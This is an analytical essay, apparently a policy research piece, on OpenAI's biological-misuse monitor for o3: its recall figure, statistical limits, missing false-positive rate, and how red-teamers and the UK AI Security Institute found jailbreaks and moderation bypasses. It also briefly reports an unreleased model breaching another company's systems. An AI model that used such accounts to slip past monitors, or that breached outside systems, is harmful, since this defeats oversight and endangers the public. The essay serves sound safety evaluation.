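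It is less clear whether the details of Safety Reasoner apply to the o3 monitor. OpenAI may have trained the monitor on experts' judgements, as it did Safety Reasoner, but it hasn't said so. The 16% figure refers only to "some of our recent launches". The use of small classifiers to select what the reasoning model examines may have begun with o3 or only later. The card mentions new classifiers for high-risk biological prompts, but it lists them as work in progress to support enforcement against accounts, not as a first stage for the monitor.

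The phrase "works from" written specifications is ambiguous, because a model can either receive a policy with the content it reviews or learn the policy during training. gpt-oss-safeguard receives its policy with each piece of content, so the operator can change it at any time. o3 learned OpenAI's policies during training and recalls them when needed. When OpenAI introduced the image monitor, it compared the approach to deliberative alignment. If the biology monitor also learned its policy during training, OpenAI would have had to retrain it after any substantial policy change, losing much of the flexibility that makes policy-based monitoring attractive.

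### The layers around the monitor

The card and the June post describe several other safeguards. Each one deals with a different way in which the others could fail.

| Layer | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | The model learns sensitive details that a user could later draw out |
| Refusal training | The model recognises a dangerous request but helps anyway |
| Reasoning monitor | A user gets past the refusals and the model writes a harmful answer |
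| Automated and human review | A user keeps changing approach after a block, or the monitor makes a mistake |
| Suspension of accounts | A user whom OpenAI has caught goes on trying |
| Referral to the police | A dangerous person loses access to ChatGPT and carries on by other means |
| Security around the model | Someone steals the model and runs it without the monitor |

OpenAI's first safeguard was to filter some harmful material out of the data before training, including sensitive content that could help the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak cannot extract information the model never learned. However, the helpful-only models' answers to the long-form biorisk questions show that the filtering left a good deal behind. Filtering also doesn't stop o3 from finding such material by searching the web.

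OpenAI trained the models to refuse high-risk biological requests without refusing harmless ones, and said in the system card that it was still working on better methods. In its standard test across all subjects, o3 complied with 84% of harmless requests that touched on safety topics and o4-mini with 81%, compared with 86% for the older o1. OpenAI gave no separate figure for biology, where a wrongly refused user might be a researcher or a doctor.

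The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models credits OpenAI for publishing a comparison of the helpful-only models with the release versions, and describes the comparison as showing the combined effect of refusals and monitoring. That seems too generous, because in the biology test OpenAI attributes the difference to the release versions' refusals and doesn't mention the monitor.

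Review and enforcement cover whole accounts as well as single conversations. A reviewer who looks at a whole account might notice that someone keeps asking about the same forbidden subject in different ways, a pattern that a monitor checking one conversation at a time may miss. OpenAI relied on human monitoring for users who try again after a block, a case that its published test of the monitor did not cover.

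OpenAI decides whether to suspend an account or refer a user to the police. The only public evidence on how it has used these measures comes from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in July 2026, which covers a later period. According to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of them to the authorities.

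OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the queries were about poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, OpenAI says it contacts the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm, and US law generally doesn't require AI companies to report such queries.

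The Decoder's summary connects the investigation with GPT-5, not o3, so it can't show how well the April 2025 safeguards worked. Account-level detection worked to the extent that OpenAI found and removed these users, but suspension only prevents further answers, so it came too late for those who had already received a guide.

Security is meant to keep anyone from copying o3's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The monitor runs on OpenAI's servers, so anyone with a copy of the weights could run o3 without it and could also train away the refusals. OpenAI listed further investment in security among its safeguards for this release. In June it described access controls, monitoring for theft and a programme to counter insider threats.

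Several layers offer much more protection than one only if they fail for different reasons. If refusals and the monitor each missed one dangerous request in a hundred, and the misses were unrelated, only one in ten thousand would get past both. But the misses are probably related, because o3 and the monitor are both OpenAI reasoning models that apply policies from the same company. If the people who wrote the biology policy overlooked some kind of dangerous request, neither model would have a rule against it.

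If the monitor misses a harmful response, a human reviewer might not see it either, since in the June description a block triggers the review. The separate classifiers for high-risk biological prompts could help if OpenAI ran them on conversations the monitor had passed. That may be their most useful role, but OpenAI didn't say whether it used them this way.

### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI has never released the biology policy that the monitor applied. In June, it said it was withholding sensitive details that could help bad actors get around its safeguards. This is a good reason to keep the exact boundaries secret, but a weaker reason to publish no summary. Even if the specifications are interpretable, outsiders without a summary can't tell whether the monitor would block the student's question about the failing virus culture, or what OpenAI counted as "unsafe" when it measured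 the monitor's recall.

The monitor's size is also unknown. A small monitor would be cheaper to run on every conversation, but it might be less capable than o3 in biology. It could then misinterpret a dangerous answer and let it through.

OpenAI also did not say whether the monitor read o3's hidden chain of thought, of which ChatGPT users can see only a summary. In April 2026, OpenAI added tests to the web version of the system card in which another model, GPT-5 Thinking, tried to detect safety-relevant behaviour. It did substantially better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and final outputs. o3 rarely followed users' instructions about its chain of thought, and its success rate fell towards 1% as the chains got longer. The hidden reasoning would therefore have been useful to the biology monitor and hard for users to tamper with. However, the tests covered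 many kinds of behaviour rather than biological misuse in particular, where most of the danger lies in the answer itself.

Unsafe information could also reach the user through the summaries. The system that writes them avoided unsafe output 95% of the time across all subjects in OpenAI's standard refusal test. OpenAI did not say whether the biology monitor checked the summaries as well as the answers.

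It is also unclear whether the monitor ran on every conversation, which the April documents don't address. In June, OpenAI described its detection systems as "always-on" and said they covered all product surfaces with frontier models. But OpenAI may have run a filter that used little compute on everything and the reasoning monitor only on what the filter selected, as it did later. In that case, the reasoning monitor, however accurate, would never check a dangerous conversation that the filter missed.

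The biggest gap may be the API, the service through which developers build o3 into their own products. Developers got access on the first day, though some had to verify their organisations. "All product surfaces" presumably includes the API, but OpenAI didn't explain how the monitor or the later steps worked there. Unlike a ChatGPT account, which usually belongs to one person, a developer's account may carry requests from thousands of people whom OpenAI can't identify, and suspending it would cut them all off. Developers can also add their own standing instructions to every request. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that this could let them get around the model's safeguards, and trained the models to put OpenAI's instructions first.

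Human review is harder in the API as well. According to Stanford CRFM, OpenAI keeps API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, but eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. The monitor could still block responses to these customers, but a reviewer might have no conversation to read afterwards. OpenAI can evidently make exceptions to its safeguards too, since participants in the laboratory trial at Active Site used o3 and o4-mini without OpenAI's safety classifiers.

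Stanford CRFM also found that OpenAI had not released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its tests of the models' safety training. The UK AI Security Institute saw an early version of the safeguards before the release, but the card does not include the institute's results.

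## What the 98.7% figure measures

The 98.7% comes from 309 conversations that red-teamers flagged as unsafe in a biological-risk campaign that took about a thousand hours. OpenAI simulated its blocking logic on those conversations afterwards and found that the monitor would have blocked 305 and missed four. That gives a recall of 98.7%, where recall is the share of truly unsafe conversations that a monitor catches:

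$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{unsafe conversations blocked}}{\text{all unsafe conversations}} = \frac{305}{309} \approx 98.7\%$$

OpenAI described the test in one short paragraph that left out details affecting how to interpret the result. It did not identify the testers or the model they used. It didn't say how many conversations they held in total, so outsiders can't work out how often the testers tried and failed to get unsafe output. It also didn't describe the four misses. A vague answer and a complete laboratory protocol would each count as one miss, though the protocol would help an attacker far more.

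The choice of model probably matters most. If the testers used something close to the released o3, each of the 309 conversations had already got past the model's refusals. The 98.7% would then measure how often the monitor catches what the model fails to refuse, and would be fairly good evidence that the two safeguards don't usually fail together. If the testers used a helpful-only version, there were no refusals to get past, and the requests were probably blunter and easier for a monitor to recognise.

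The testers flagged about one conversation every three hours, which suggests that they met some resistance. A model trained to answer everything would presumably have produced something unsafe within minutes. OpenAI also called the set "challenging", but neither the pace nor that description is conclusive.

The 309 conversations also include only answers that the testers recognised as unsafe. If a model gave a dangerous answer that looked harmless to the tester, nobody flagged it, so it could not count as a miss. Such answers are probably harder for the monitor to catch too, so leaving them out would make recall look better than it was. Gaps in OpenAI's biology policy would have the same effect if the testers, like the monitor, relied on it.

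### The margin of error

The monitor missed only four of the 309 conversations, and by chance it might have missed two or eight. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to allow for this, gives a 95% interval for recall of about 96.7% to 99.6%. A monitor with a true recall of 96.7% would have a 2.5% chance of missing four or fewer, and one with a true recall of 99.6% would have about a 2.5% chance of missing four or more. The monitor's true miss rate on conversations like these could therefore be anywhere from about one in 280 to one in 30. OpenAI did not publish an interval for this result.

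The calculation treats the 309 conversations as independent, which they probably weren't. A tester who finds an approach that works is likely to use it again on other questions. If the testers had used 60 distinct approaches and all four misses came from one of them, the same calculation would count one failure in 60 approaches, and the lower end of the interval would be about 91%.

Even a correct interval would account only for chance in which conversations ended up in the set, not for whether the set resembles real misuse. Someone with no experience of getting around safeguards might just ask for what they want, and the monitor would probably catch more than 98.7% of such requests. A patient person who studies how the system responds might do better than the red-teamers did. That person matters more for a policy about severe harm, but the test is less informative about them.

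Two months after the release, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a much higher standard for models that OpenAI expected to reach High, including successors to o3, rather than for the o3 monitor. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), he said that neither 99% nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient and that OpenAI needed "near perfection", with human monitoring and enforcement to deal quickly with whatever automated detection missed.

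A test of this size could not have shown a miss rate below one in 100,000. Even if the monitor had caught all 309 conversations, OpenAI could have claimed with 95% confidence only that recall was at least 99%. Showing the lower miss rate would take about 300,000 unsafe conversations without a miss. At the pace of the o3 campaign, red-teamers would need nearly a million hours to collect them, or almost 500 years of full-time work for one person. Automated testing could produce more conversations, but someone would still have to establish that they were realistic and unsafe. This is a good reason not to rest the case for a safeguard on recall alone.

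### How news reports described the result

OpenAI measured the share of flagged conversations from one campaign that the monitor would have blocked. Nobody knows the share for all the risky prompts that people send to o3, but several news reports made that broader claim. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reported that the monitor "successfully blocked 98.7% of risky prompts", and Nerdschalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate* reported that it blocks 98.7% of "biorisk-related prompts". Nerdschalk's wording is also too broad because it includes questions from vaccine researchers and students, and a monitor that blocked 98.7% of those would make o3 nearly useless to them.

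Gülen (2025) wrote in *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* that "the models declined to respond to risky prompts 98.7% of the time". The quote describes refusals, which OpenAI tested separately. On jailbreaks written by human red-teamers, o3's output was safe in about 100% of cases and o4-mini's in 99%. On StrongReject, an academic collection of common jailbreaks, the scores were 97% and 96%. These figures are easy to confuse with the 98.7% because they are so close, but they cover all kinds of harmful content, and OpenAI gave no jailbreak score for biology alone.

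o3 resisted almost all of the human-written jailbreaks in a fixed set of prompts from earlier red-teaming. People who were free to invent new ones still produced 309 unsafe conversations. This contrast shows the limits of a fixed test only if they were using o3 or a similar model. Gülen attributes the conversations to o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI did not name the model.

Reports also disagreed with the card about what the conversations were for. Nerdschalk wrote that the testers flagged them "to help train the system", and Gülen wrote that the work was done to develop the monitor. OpenAI wrote that it *evaluated* the monitor on them. This matters because models tend to do better on examples they were trained on, so a score on those examples would be much weaker evidence of how the monitor would do on new conversations. The word "evaluated" usually implies that OpenAI kept the 309 conversations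 out of the monitor's development, for example when choosing how confident the monitor had to be before it blocked something, but OpenAI did not say so explicitly.

### The missing false-positive rate

A monitor that blocked every conversation would have a recall of 100%, so readers also need the false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags, to judge how well it discriminates. OpenAI did not publish this rate for o3.

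*RefusalBench* (2026), which tested how 19 AI models respond to biological research prompts, uses Youden's J, an index that accounts for both kinds of error. For a monitor, J is recall minus the false-positive rate, so a monitor that blocks everything scores zero. J would be a better summary than recall, but it can still be very high when most of a monitor's flags are wrong, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones.

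If 100 out of a million conversations about biology were harmful, a monitor with 98.7% recall would flag about 99 of them. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Its J would be 97.7%, but its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be only about 1%. The table shows how precision changes with the false-positive rate. All inputs except recall are made up.

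| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | About 100 | 50% |

The lowest precision OpenAI could accept depends on what it does with a flag. If a flag only blocks an answer, a 1% false-positive rate means that one in a hundred harmless biology conversations has an answer wrongly blocked, which is annoying but perhaps tolerable. If a person reviews each flag, the reviewer reads about a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one. If a few flags were enough to suspend an account, OpenAI would mostly be suspending innocent users.

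OpenAI evidently had this in mind, because it wanted its planned classifiers for account enforcement to have "greater recall and precision". Its current help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, tells users that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. That is the right message if many flags are false, but OpenAI doesn't publish how many are.

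*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) provides a little outside evidence on harmless requests. Mahato sent 181 biology questions that a public dataset labels as legitimate to four hosted models, including o4-mini. Mahato recorded no provider-side refusals for o4-mini, compared with refusals on about a third of the questions for each of two Anthropic models. This is encouraging, but zero out of 181 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, which would mean 20,000 false alarms in the hypothetical million. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's monitor was running during the test, which took place more than a year after the release.

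Average rates also don't show which conversations a monitor gets wrong. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests AI agents on routine research tasks and on tasks that conceal a threat. It found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology, so an agent might refuse harmless work that contained alarming keywords and miss a hazard hidden in a data file. A monitor that reasons about a written policy should depend less on keywords. To check that, OpenAI would need to test it on harmless conversations that sound dangerous and dangerous ones that sound harmless, but the 309-conversation test included no harmless conversations.

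*BioSecBench-Refusal* also argues that there is no single correct balance between missed threats and refused research, because the acceptable level of risk depends on human values. OpenAI could reasonably have chosen to block many harmless questions to catch a few more dangerous ones. Without a false-positive rate, users and outside researchers can't tell what balance it chose.

### Trying again after a block

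The test used completed conversations, so nobody could respond to a block by changing approach. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had not simulated such "adaptive attacks", and CADE and Gülen reported this limitation correctly.

The effect could be large. The monitor missed about 1.3% of the conversations. If someone made ten attempts and each had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is

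$$1 - \left(\frac{305}{309}\right)^{10} \approx 12\%.$$

Allowing for the margin of error in recall, the chance could be from about 3.5% to 28%. After 54 attempts, at least one success would be more likely than not.

Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the chance of success. If the monitor misses requests because its policy has a gap on one subject, repeating a request on another subject won't help. In the extreme case, the monitor would always catch the same 98.7% of requests and always miss the other 1.3%, so ten attempts at the same request would be no more likely to succeed than one. But a person can learn from each block and change the next attempt, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed. The 12% therefore illustrates how quickly a small miss rate can add up, and shouldn't be taken as an estimate for o3.

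A novice trying to make a biological weapon would need answers to many questions, and if each had to get past the monitor by luck, the chance of getting them all would be tiny. The bigger danger is a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of harmful requests, because someone who had one could get all the answers they needed. The test's recall doesn't measure how hard such a method would be to find, because the conversations were fixed before the monitor judged them.

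Action against accounts limits the number of attempts. If OpenAI suspended every account at its third block, the same calculation would give a user about a 4% chance of success before losing the account. But such a strict rule would be practical only if the false-positive rate were low. At a rate of 1%, a researcher who had 300 harmless biology conversations would expect about three blocks. The missing false-positive rate therefore affects safety as well as convenience, because OpenAI can act quickly on repeated blocks only if most of them are correct.

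Some later evidence suggests that repeated attempts attract attention. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, red-teamed the company's biological safeguards from May 2025. Towards the end of the work, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks on the full system, and it set off many moderation flags in the process. OpenAI concluded that a real attacker would probably be flagged and eventually banned. But OpenAI had been strengthening the safeguards for months during the testing, which included those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, so the results don't show how quickly it would have caught someone using o3 in April 2025.

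### Measuring the effort an attacker needs

How much protection a monitor provides depends on what happens after a block as well as on its recall. If each attempt independently had a 1.3% chance of success, a person would need about 77 attempts on average. At two minutes per attempt, with no consequence for being blocked, that would take about two and a half hours. If the person lost an account after every block and needed a day to replace it, getting past the same monitor would take about eleven weeks.

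Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring that effort directly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In theirs, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get answers through the safeguards, in any order and with as many attempts as they like. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-teamer of requests fulfilled against time spent.

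Constant bans would slow the red-teamers down and make the results erratic, so Clymer and colleagues test bans separately. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score instead of locking them out. Another team works out how long it takes to get a new account, which determines how much time to add.

The developer then combines the results with estimates of how long novices would be willing to spend on an attack and how likely they would be to succeed. This gives an estimate of how much harm releasing the safeguarded model would add. Some inputs are expert judgements, so the final number could be badly wrong. But the method makes those judgements visible, and a safeguard that a few hours of searching could defeat would count as weak, however high its recall on a fixed set.

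Clymer and colleagues published their method in May 2025, after o3's release, and designed it for a model that would be dangerous without safeguards. OpenAI had concluded that o3 was not such a model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the same work, notes that a developer can instead argue that a model's capabilities don't pose an unacceptable risk even without mitigation.

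The AI Security Institute had published more general guidance before the release. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends five steps, which the table compares with what OpenAI published about o3's biological safeguards.

| Recommended step | What OpenAI published in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom | No specific requirement for the monitor |
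| List the planned safeguards | A short list |
| Gather evidence that they work, with help from third parties | Recall on 309 conversations, with no outside results |
| Plan regular reassessment | A general expectation that the safeguards would evolve |
| Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient | No published judgement |

The institute's first suggested step is to turn a policy into a requirement that names the people the safeguard is meant to stop and states the assumptions behind it. This step would change how people read the 98.7% figure more than the others would. For o3, OpenAI might have said that a novice working for a month should not be able to get a complete set of instructions. Readers could then ask whether the test supported that claim. Without a requirement, nobody can say whether 98.7% is high enough.

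### Testing the whole system

The monitor's score also applies to ChatGPT only if ChatGPT sends the monitor every conversation it should check and acts on the monitor's output. OpenAI tested the blocking logic in simulation, so a fault in the connection between the two would not have affected the score.

The UK institute found such faults in OpenAI's products while red-teaming in 2025. OpenAI had configured the products in ways that let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed the problems and called end-to-end testing "especially beneficial".

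Testing the whole system creates a different difficulty, which is working out which part deserves the credit. Mahato divides the path from a request to an answer into two stages. In Mahato's notation, $P$ is 1 if the provider refuses a request and 0 if it doesn't, and $D$ is 1 if a later safeguard intervenes on a request that reaches it. The overall intervention is

$$I = P + (1 - P)D.$$

The later safeguard can only add something when $P = 0$. In one experiment, Mahato put additional safeguards behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and sent it 47 potentially dangerous biology prompts. The complete system intervened on all 47, but the provider had refused every one before the added safeguards received anything, so the result doesn't show that they worked.

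OpenAI avoided this mistake by reporting the monitor's performance on its own. But it didn't report the total number of conversations in the same campaign, which readers would need to estimate how well refusals and monitoring worked together against those testers. If testers using o3 had 1,000 conversations and 309 became unsafe, refusals stopped about two thirds of their attempts, compared with about 99% if they had 30,000. Four harmful answers would have got past both safeguards in either case, whether out of 1,000 conversations or 30,000.

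Mahato also tested whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate users. On a second set of 104 pairs of harmless and adversarial prompts, the two complete systems intervened on 40% and 30% of the harmless ones, above the 20% limit Mahato had set in advance. Both still intervened much more often on the adversarial prompts, so reporting only the difference between the two rates would have made the systems look useful.

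The paper does not claim that any of these interventions reduced biological risk. A safeguard might block an answer that the person could easily find elsewhere, or allow one that contains the crucial detail. Mahato tried using AI models to judge how much dangerous information remained in an edited answer, but none met Mahato's preset accuracy standards. So even a well-designed test of blocking does not show how much harm the blocking prevents. Measuring that for o3 would require evidence of what people could do with the answers that got through, compared with what they could do without o3.

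### The UK institute's access to o3's safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute had early access to o3's safeguards and was well placed to provide independent evidence about the monitor, but neither the institute nor OpenAI appears to have published what it found. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, discusses its work with OpenAI in general terms and gives no result for o3. OpenAI's account, published at the same time, describes testing that began in May and names only ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. That testing was not tied to a single launch and took place while o3 was available, so it may have covered parts of the same system, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

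The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Between two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, the time an expert needed to break the biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The institute doesn't name the systems, so neither result can be attributed to o3. It also cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate the level of risk, since the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

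According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238*, NBC News was able to bypass the safety guardrails of o4-mini and three other OpenAI models. It is unclear whether the biology monitor was active for o4-mini in those tests, so they may show only that the model's refusals failed.

Government testers have published results about other OpenAI models. NIST, the US standards agency, hosts an account of joint US and UK tests of o1's capabilities. In 2026, the UK institute reported that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. Evidently the institute could publish unfavourable results, at least by then. There may be no such result for o3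 because the institute found little, shared its findings privately, or had too little time with an early version to reach a conclusion.

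## What it means to add safeguards to a model rated below High

SAG ruled that o3 was below High, so OpenAI could deploy the monitor and publish one test of it without saying whether the monitor had passed. If SAG had ruled o3 High, OpenAI would have had to show before release that the monitor and the safeguards around it were good enough. The table compares the requirements OpenAI set itself for models rated High in biology and chemistry with what it reported about o3.

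| Duty at High | What OpenAI reported for o3 |
|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards that meet the High standard before release | Refusal training, the monitor, human review and account enforcement, with no statement about the standard |
| Security controls that meet the High standard | "Further investment" in security, with no statement about the standard |
| A way to measure each safeguard, and a score it must reach | One result for the monitor and no required score |
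| A Safeguards Report | None |
| A finding by SAG that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | None |
| Published information about the safeguards | A short description, which the rules did not require |

o3 had something in four of the six rows. The two empty ones are those in which somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. SAG may have discussed that privately, but OpenAI reported only its ruling on capability.

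The last row is to OpenAI's credit. For every major release, the company promises to publish its capability results and its reasons for deploying the model, but it promises information about safeguards only for models beyond its High threshold. It therefore had no duty to publish the 98.7% figure or to disclose that the test left out adaptive attacks.

Security is the most dangerous requirement to delay. OpenAI's security controls for High models include strict limits on who can access the model, round-the-clock monitoring, and regular outside audits with public summaries. The company probably had many of these controls already, but it didn't say which. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a developer should have most of them before it has a model worth stealing. That seems right, because if OpenAI had discovered in May 2025 that o3 was High, it could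 have tightened the monitor within days but couldn't have undone an earlier theft of the weights.

### The tests OpenAI suggests

Appendix C.1 of the framework gives examples of misuse safeguards and ways to test them. OpenAI would have to show that every plausible known route to severe harm is covered by at least one of three claims. These are robustness (users can't get the harmful help), usage monitoring (the company stops or catches them in time) and "trust-based access" (the people who get the model won't use it to cause the harm). OpenAI could hardly have made the third claim for o3, which it gave to paying subscribers on the first day, or for o4-mini, which free users could try. A safeguards case for either model would have needed the other two claims.

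For those two claims, the appendix suggests the tests in the table below.

| Suggested test | What OpenAI published with o3 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming that relates success to the resources spent | 309 unsafe conversations from about a thousand hours, on an unnamed model |
| Jailbreak benchmarks | Scores across all harmful subjects, none for biology alone |
| Jailbreak bounties, and how often jailbreaks turn up in real use | Nothing |
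| Precision and recall of each monitoring and review mechanism | Recall for the monitor |
| Response times for human monitoring teams, and their record of meeting them | Nothing |
| Time taken to fix a newly discovered jailbreak | Nothing |
| Red-teamers' success in opening accounts without detection | Nothing |

The 98.7% figure is the right kind of evidence, but it is only half of one test of one mechanism. The biggest omission is probably how quickly human reviewers respond. OpenAI relied on these reviewers to deal with people who keep trying after a block, and a reviewer who reads the case a week later may be too late. The number of new accounts a banned user can open matters for the same reason.

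OpenAI may have run some of these tests without publishing them. It calls the appendix illustrative, says many of the techniques need more research, and doesn't say how many of the tests a High model would have to pass.

### Release on grounds of inability

A developer can defend a release by arguing that the model lacks a dangerous capability or that safeguards will stop people from misusing it. OpenAI's formal case for o3 relied on the first argument. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that because the two models were below High, "they did not trigger a Safeguards Report". A day earlier, in the framework, OpenAI had written that until then "our models' own limitations" had given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy.

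The grounds OpenAI gave in the system card for releasing the models would have been just as strong without the monitor.

If SAG was right that o3 was below High, the monitor could have failed often without any novice getting the kind of help that the High threshold describes. If SAG was wrong, OpenAI had released a High model to the public, and only the refusals, the monitor and the human reviewers could stop a novice from getting that help. Those safeguards may have been enough, but OpenAI had never formally judged that they were. The monitor's recall figure can't replace that judgement, because there was no score it had to reach. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that its board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed its approach to biological risk, but did not say what the committee concluded. A review of the general approach is also not a finding that o3's safeguards were sufficient.

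A mistaken rating could also affect models derived from the one rated. OpenAI can derive a model by fine-tuning an existing one or by distilling it, which means training another, usually smaller, model on its outputs. Under the framework, a model derived in either way from one below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think its capability has risen significantly. If o3 was really High, a model derived from it might have been High too, and OpenAI would have had no automatic reason to check.

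The framework requires OpenAI to reassess a model when it changes the deployment so much that the existing reports no longer apply, for example by letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the weights, or adding significant features. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a ruling clears a model only for the conditions OpenAI assumed when it tested the model. However, turning off the monitor would probably not have counted as such a change for o3. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do without its refusals, and turning off the monitor would not have changed those capabilities. There was also no Safeguards Report for o3 that could have become outdated.

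The monitor was useful even if the models were rightly rated below High, because High covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A poison meant for one person falls far below that, and according to OpenAI, the queries that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026 were mostly about poisons. To that extent, a biological and chemical monitor on a model below High is ordinary content moderation for an unusually dangerous subject.

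### OpenAI's reasons for acting early

The April system card gives only a general reason for adding the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that reasoning had made its models more capable, and that it was developing and deploying new mitigations in response. In the card's conclusion, OpenAI described the mitigations as addressing potential risks "proactively".

Another promise in the framework fits the decision better. If a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI says it will start work on the safeguards for that threshold before any formal ruling. OpenAI did more than it had promised by putting the monitor on o3. The promise covers only starting the work, so OpenAI could have kept it by building a monitor and leaving it switched off. It also covers only a model that itself looks likely to cross, whereas OpenAI's forecast in April was about its models in general.

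OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in June, when it announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. It said it had already rolled out initial versions of its plan for such models on many current ones, "like o3, which remain below the High capability threshold". This had let it significantly improve its technical systems and fix problems in human review before either was required. OpenAI also said it did not rely wholly on its capability tests because they rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon. It considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding what level of safeguards was sufficient.

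These are good reasons, but OpenAI gave them two months after the release and may have simplified its account in hindsight. The April card doesn't describe o3 as a trial run for High. OpenAI also published no figures from before and after the improvements, so outsiders can't verify that they were significant.

### Early safeguards as a margin for error

The strongest argument for the monitor is that SAG might have been wrong. A simple model shows how much this argument depends on the quality of the safeguards. Let $p$ be the probability that a model ruled below High is really High, $m$ the share of serious attempts at misuse that get past the safeguards, and $H$ the harm to expect from a High model with no safeguards. The expected harm from a mistaken ruling is then

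$$E = p \times m \times H.$$

With no safeguards, $m$ is 1, so if $p$ is 10%, the expected harm is 10% of $H$. Safeguards that stop four out of five serious attempts reduce it to 2% of $H$. These numbers are made up, but they show that safeguards can be worth having even if they fall well short of what a High model would need.

OpenAI could instead have built the margin into the rating. Zach Stein-Perlman, the critic of the framework mentioned earlier, points out that capability tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, but a developer needs an upper bound. The developer can get one by adding a buffer, a cautious estimate of how much more capability better testing would reveal. OpenAI's framework doesn't include a buffer. Even a modest one would probably have made o3 High, since OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of that threshold.

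The best reply to the argument from margins is that a buffer in the rating would have triggered every duty in the first table, while the monitor triggered none. A margin is useful only if its rough size is known, and $m$ is unknown and could be 2% or 60% for the patient, inventive users who matter most.

Mowshowitz is sceptical that layered safeguards of this kind can do more than delay harm, because nobody knows how to make them robust. But he makes an exception for models that were already very close to the threshold, as o3 was according to OpenAI. So even on a fairly pessimistic view of monitors, o3 was about the best model to use one on.

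Mowshowitz also thinks it very unwise to rely only on automated tests near a threshold. SAG could have asked for a deep dive on o3, such as a laboratory study with novices, but OpenAI reported none. A deep dive would have lowered $p$, whereas the monitor could only lower $m$. The only obstacle to doing both was that laboratory studies take months.

### Practice and earlier protection

Monitoring systems rarely work perfectly the first time. The UK institute, for example, discovered that some OpenAI products let harmful content bypass moderation. It is better to find such faults in the safeguards on a model that can't do severe harm. The people who test safeguards also need practice. OpenAI said in June that most expert red-teamers can't judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, while most biologists have little experience breaking a model's defences. It was pairing red-teamers with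 biologists for its most sophisticated tests, and a company can't assemble such teams in the week before a launch.

Adding safeguards to a model rated below High is useful beyond o3 because OpenAI expects to reuse safeguards across models, so that most new releases need few new ones.

OpenAI's later experience in cybersecurity shows how strengthening safeguards after a model has become more capable can disrupt its development. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached Critical in that category. Shortly before, another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. Many Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could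 move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays". These risks came from testing models inside the company, so the comparison with o3 is loose, but it suggests that building safeguards early can be cheaper as well as safer.

OpenAI could have practised without blocking anyone by running the monitor silently and having staff review what it would have blocked. That would have revealed many of the same faults without interrupting any vaccine researchers. But it would not have shown how people behave after a block, which OpenAI's published test left out. That alone probably made live blocking worthwhile, provided false alarms were rare. OpenAI didn't publish the false-positive rate, so outsiders can't check whether they were.

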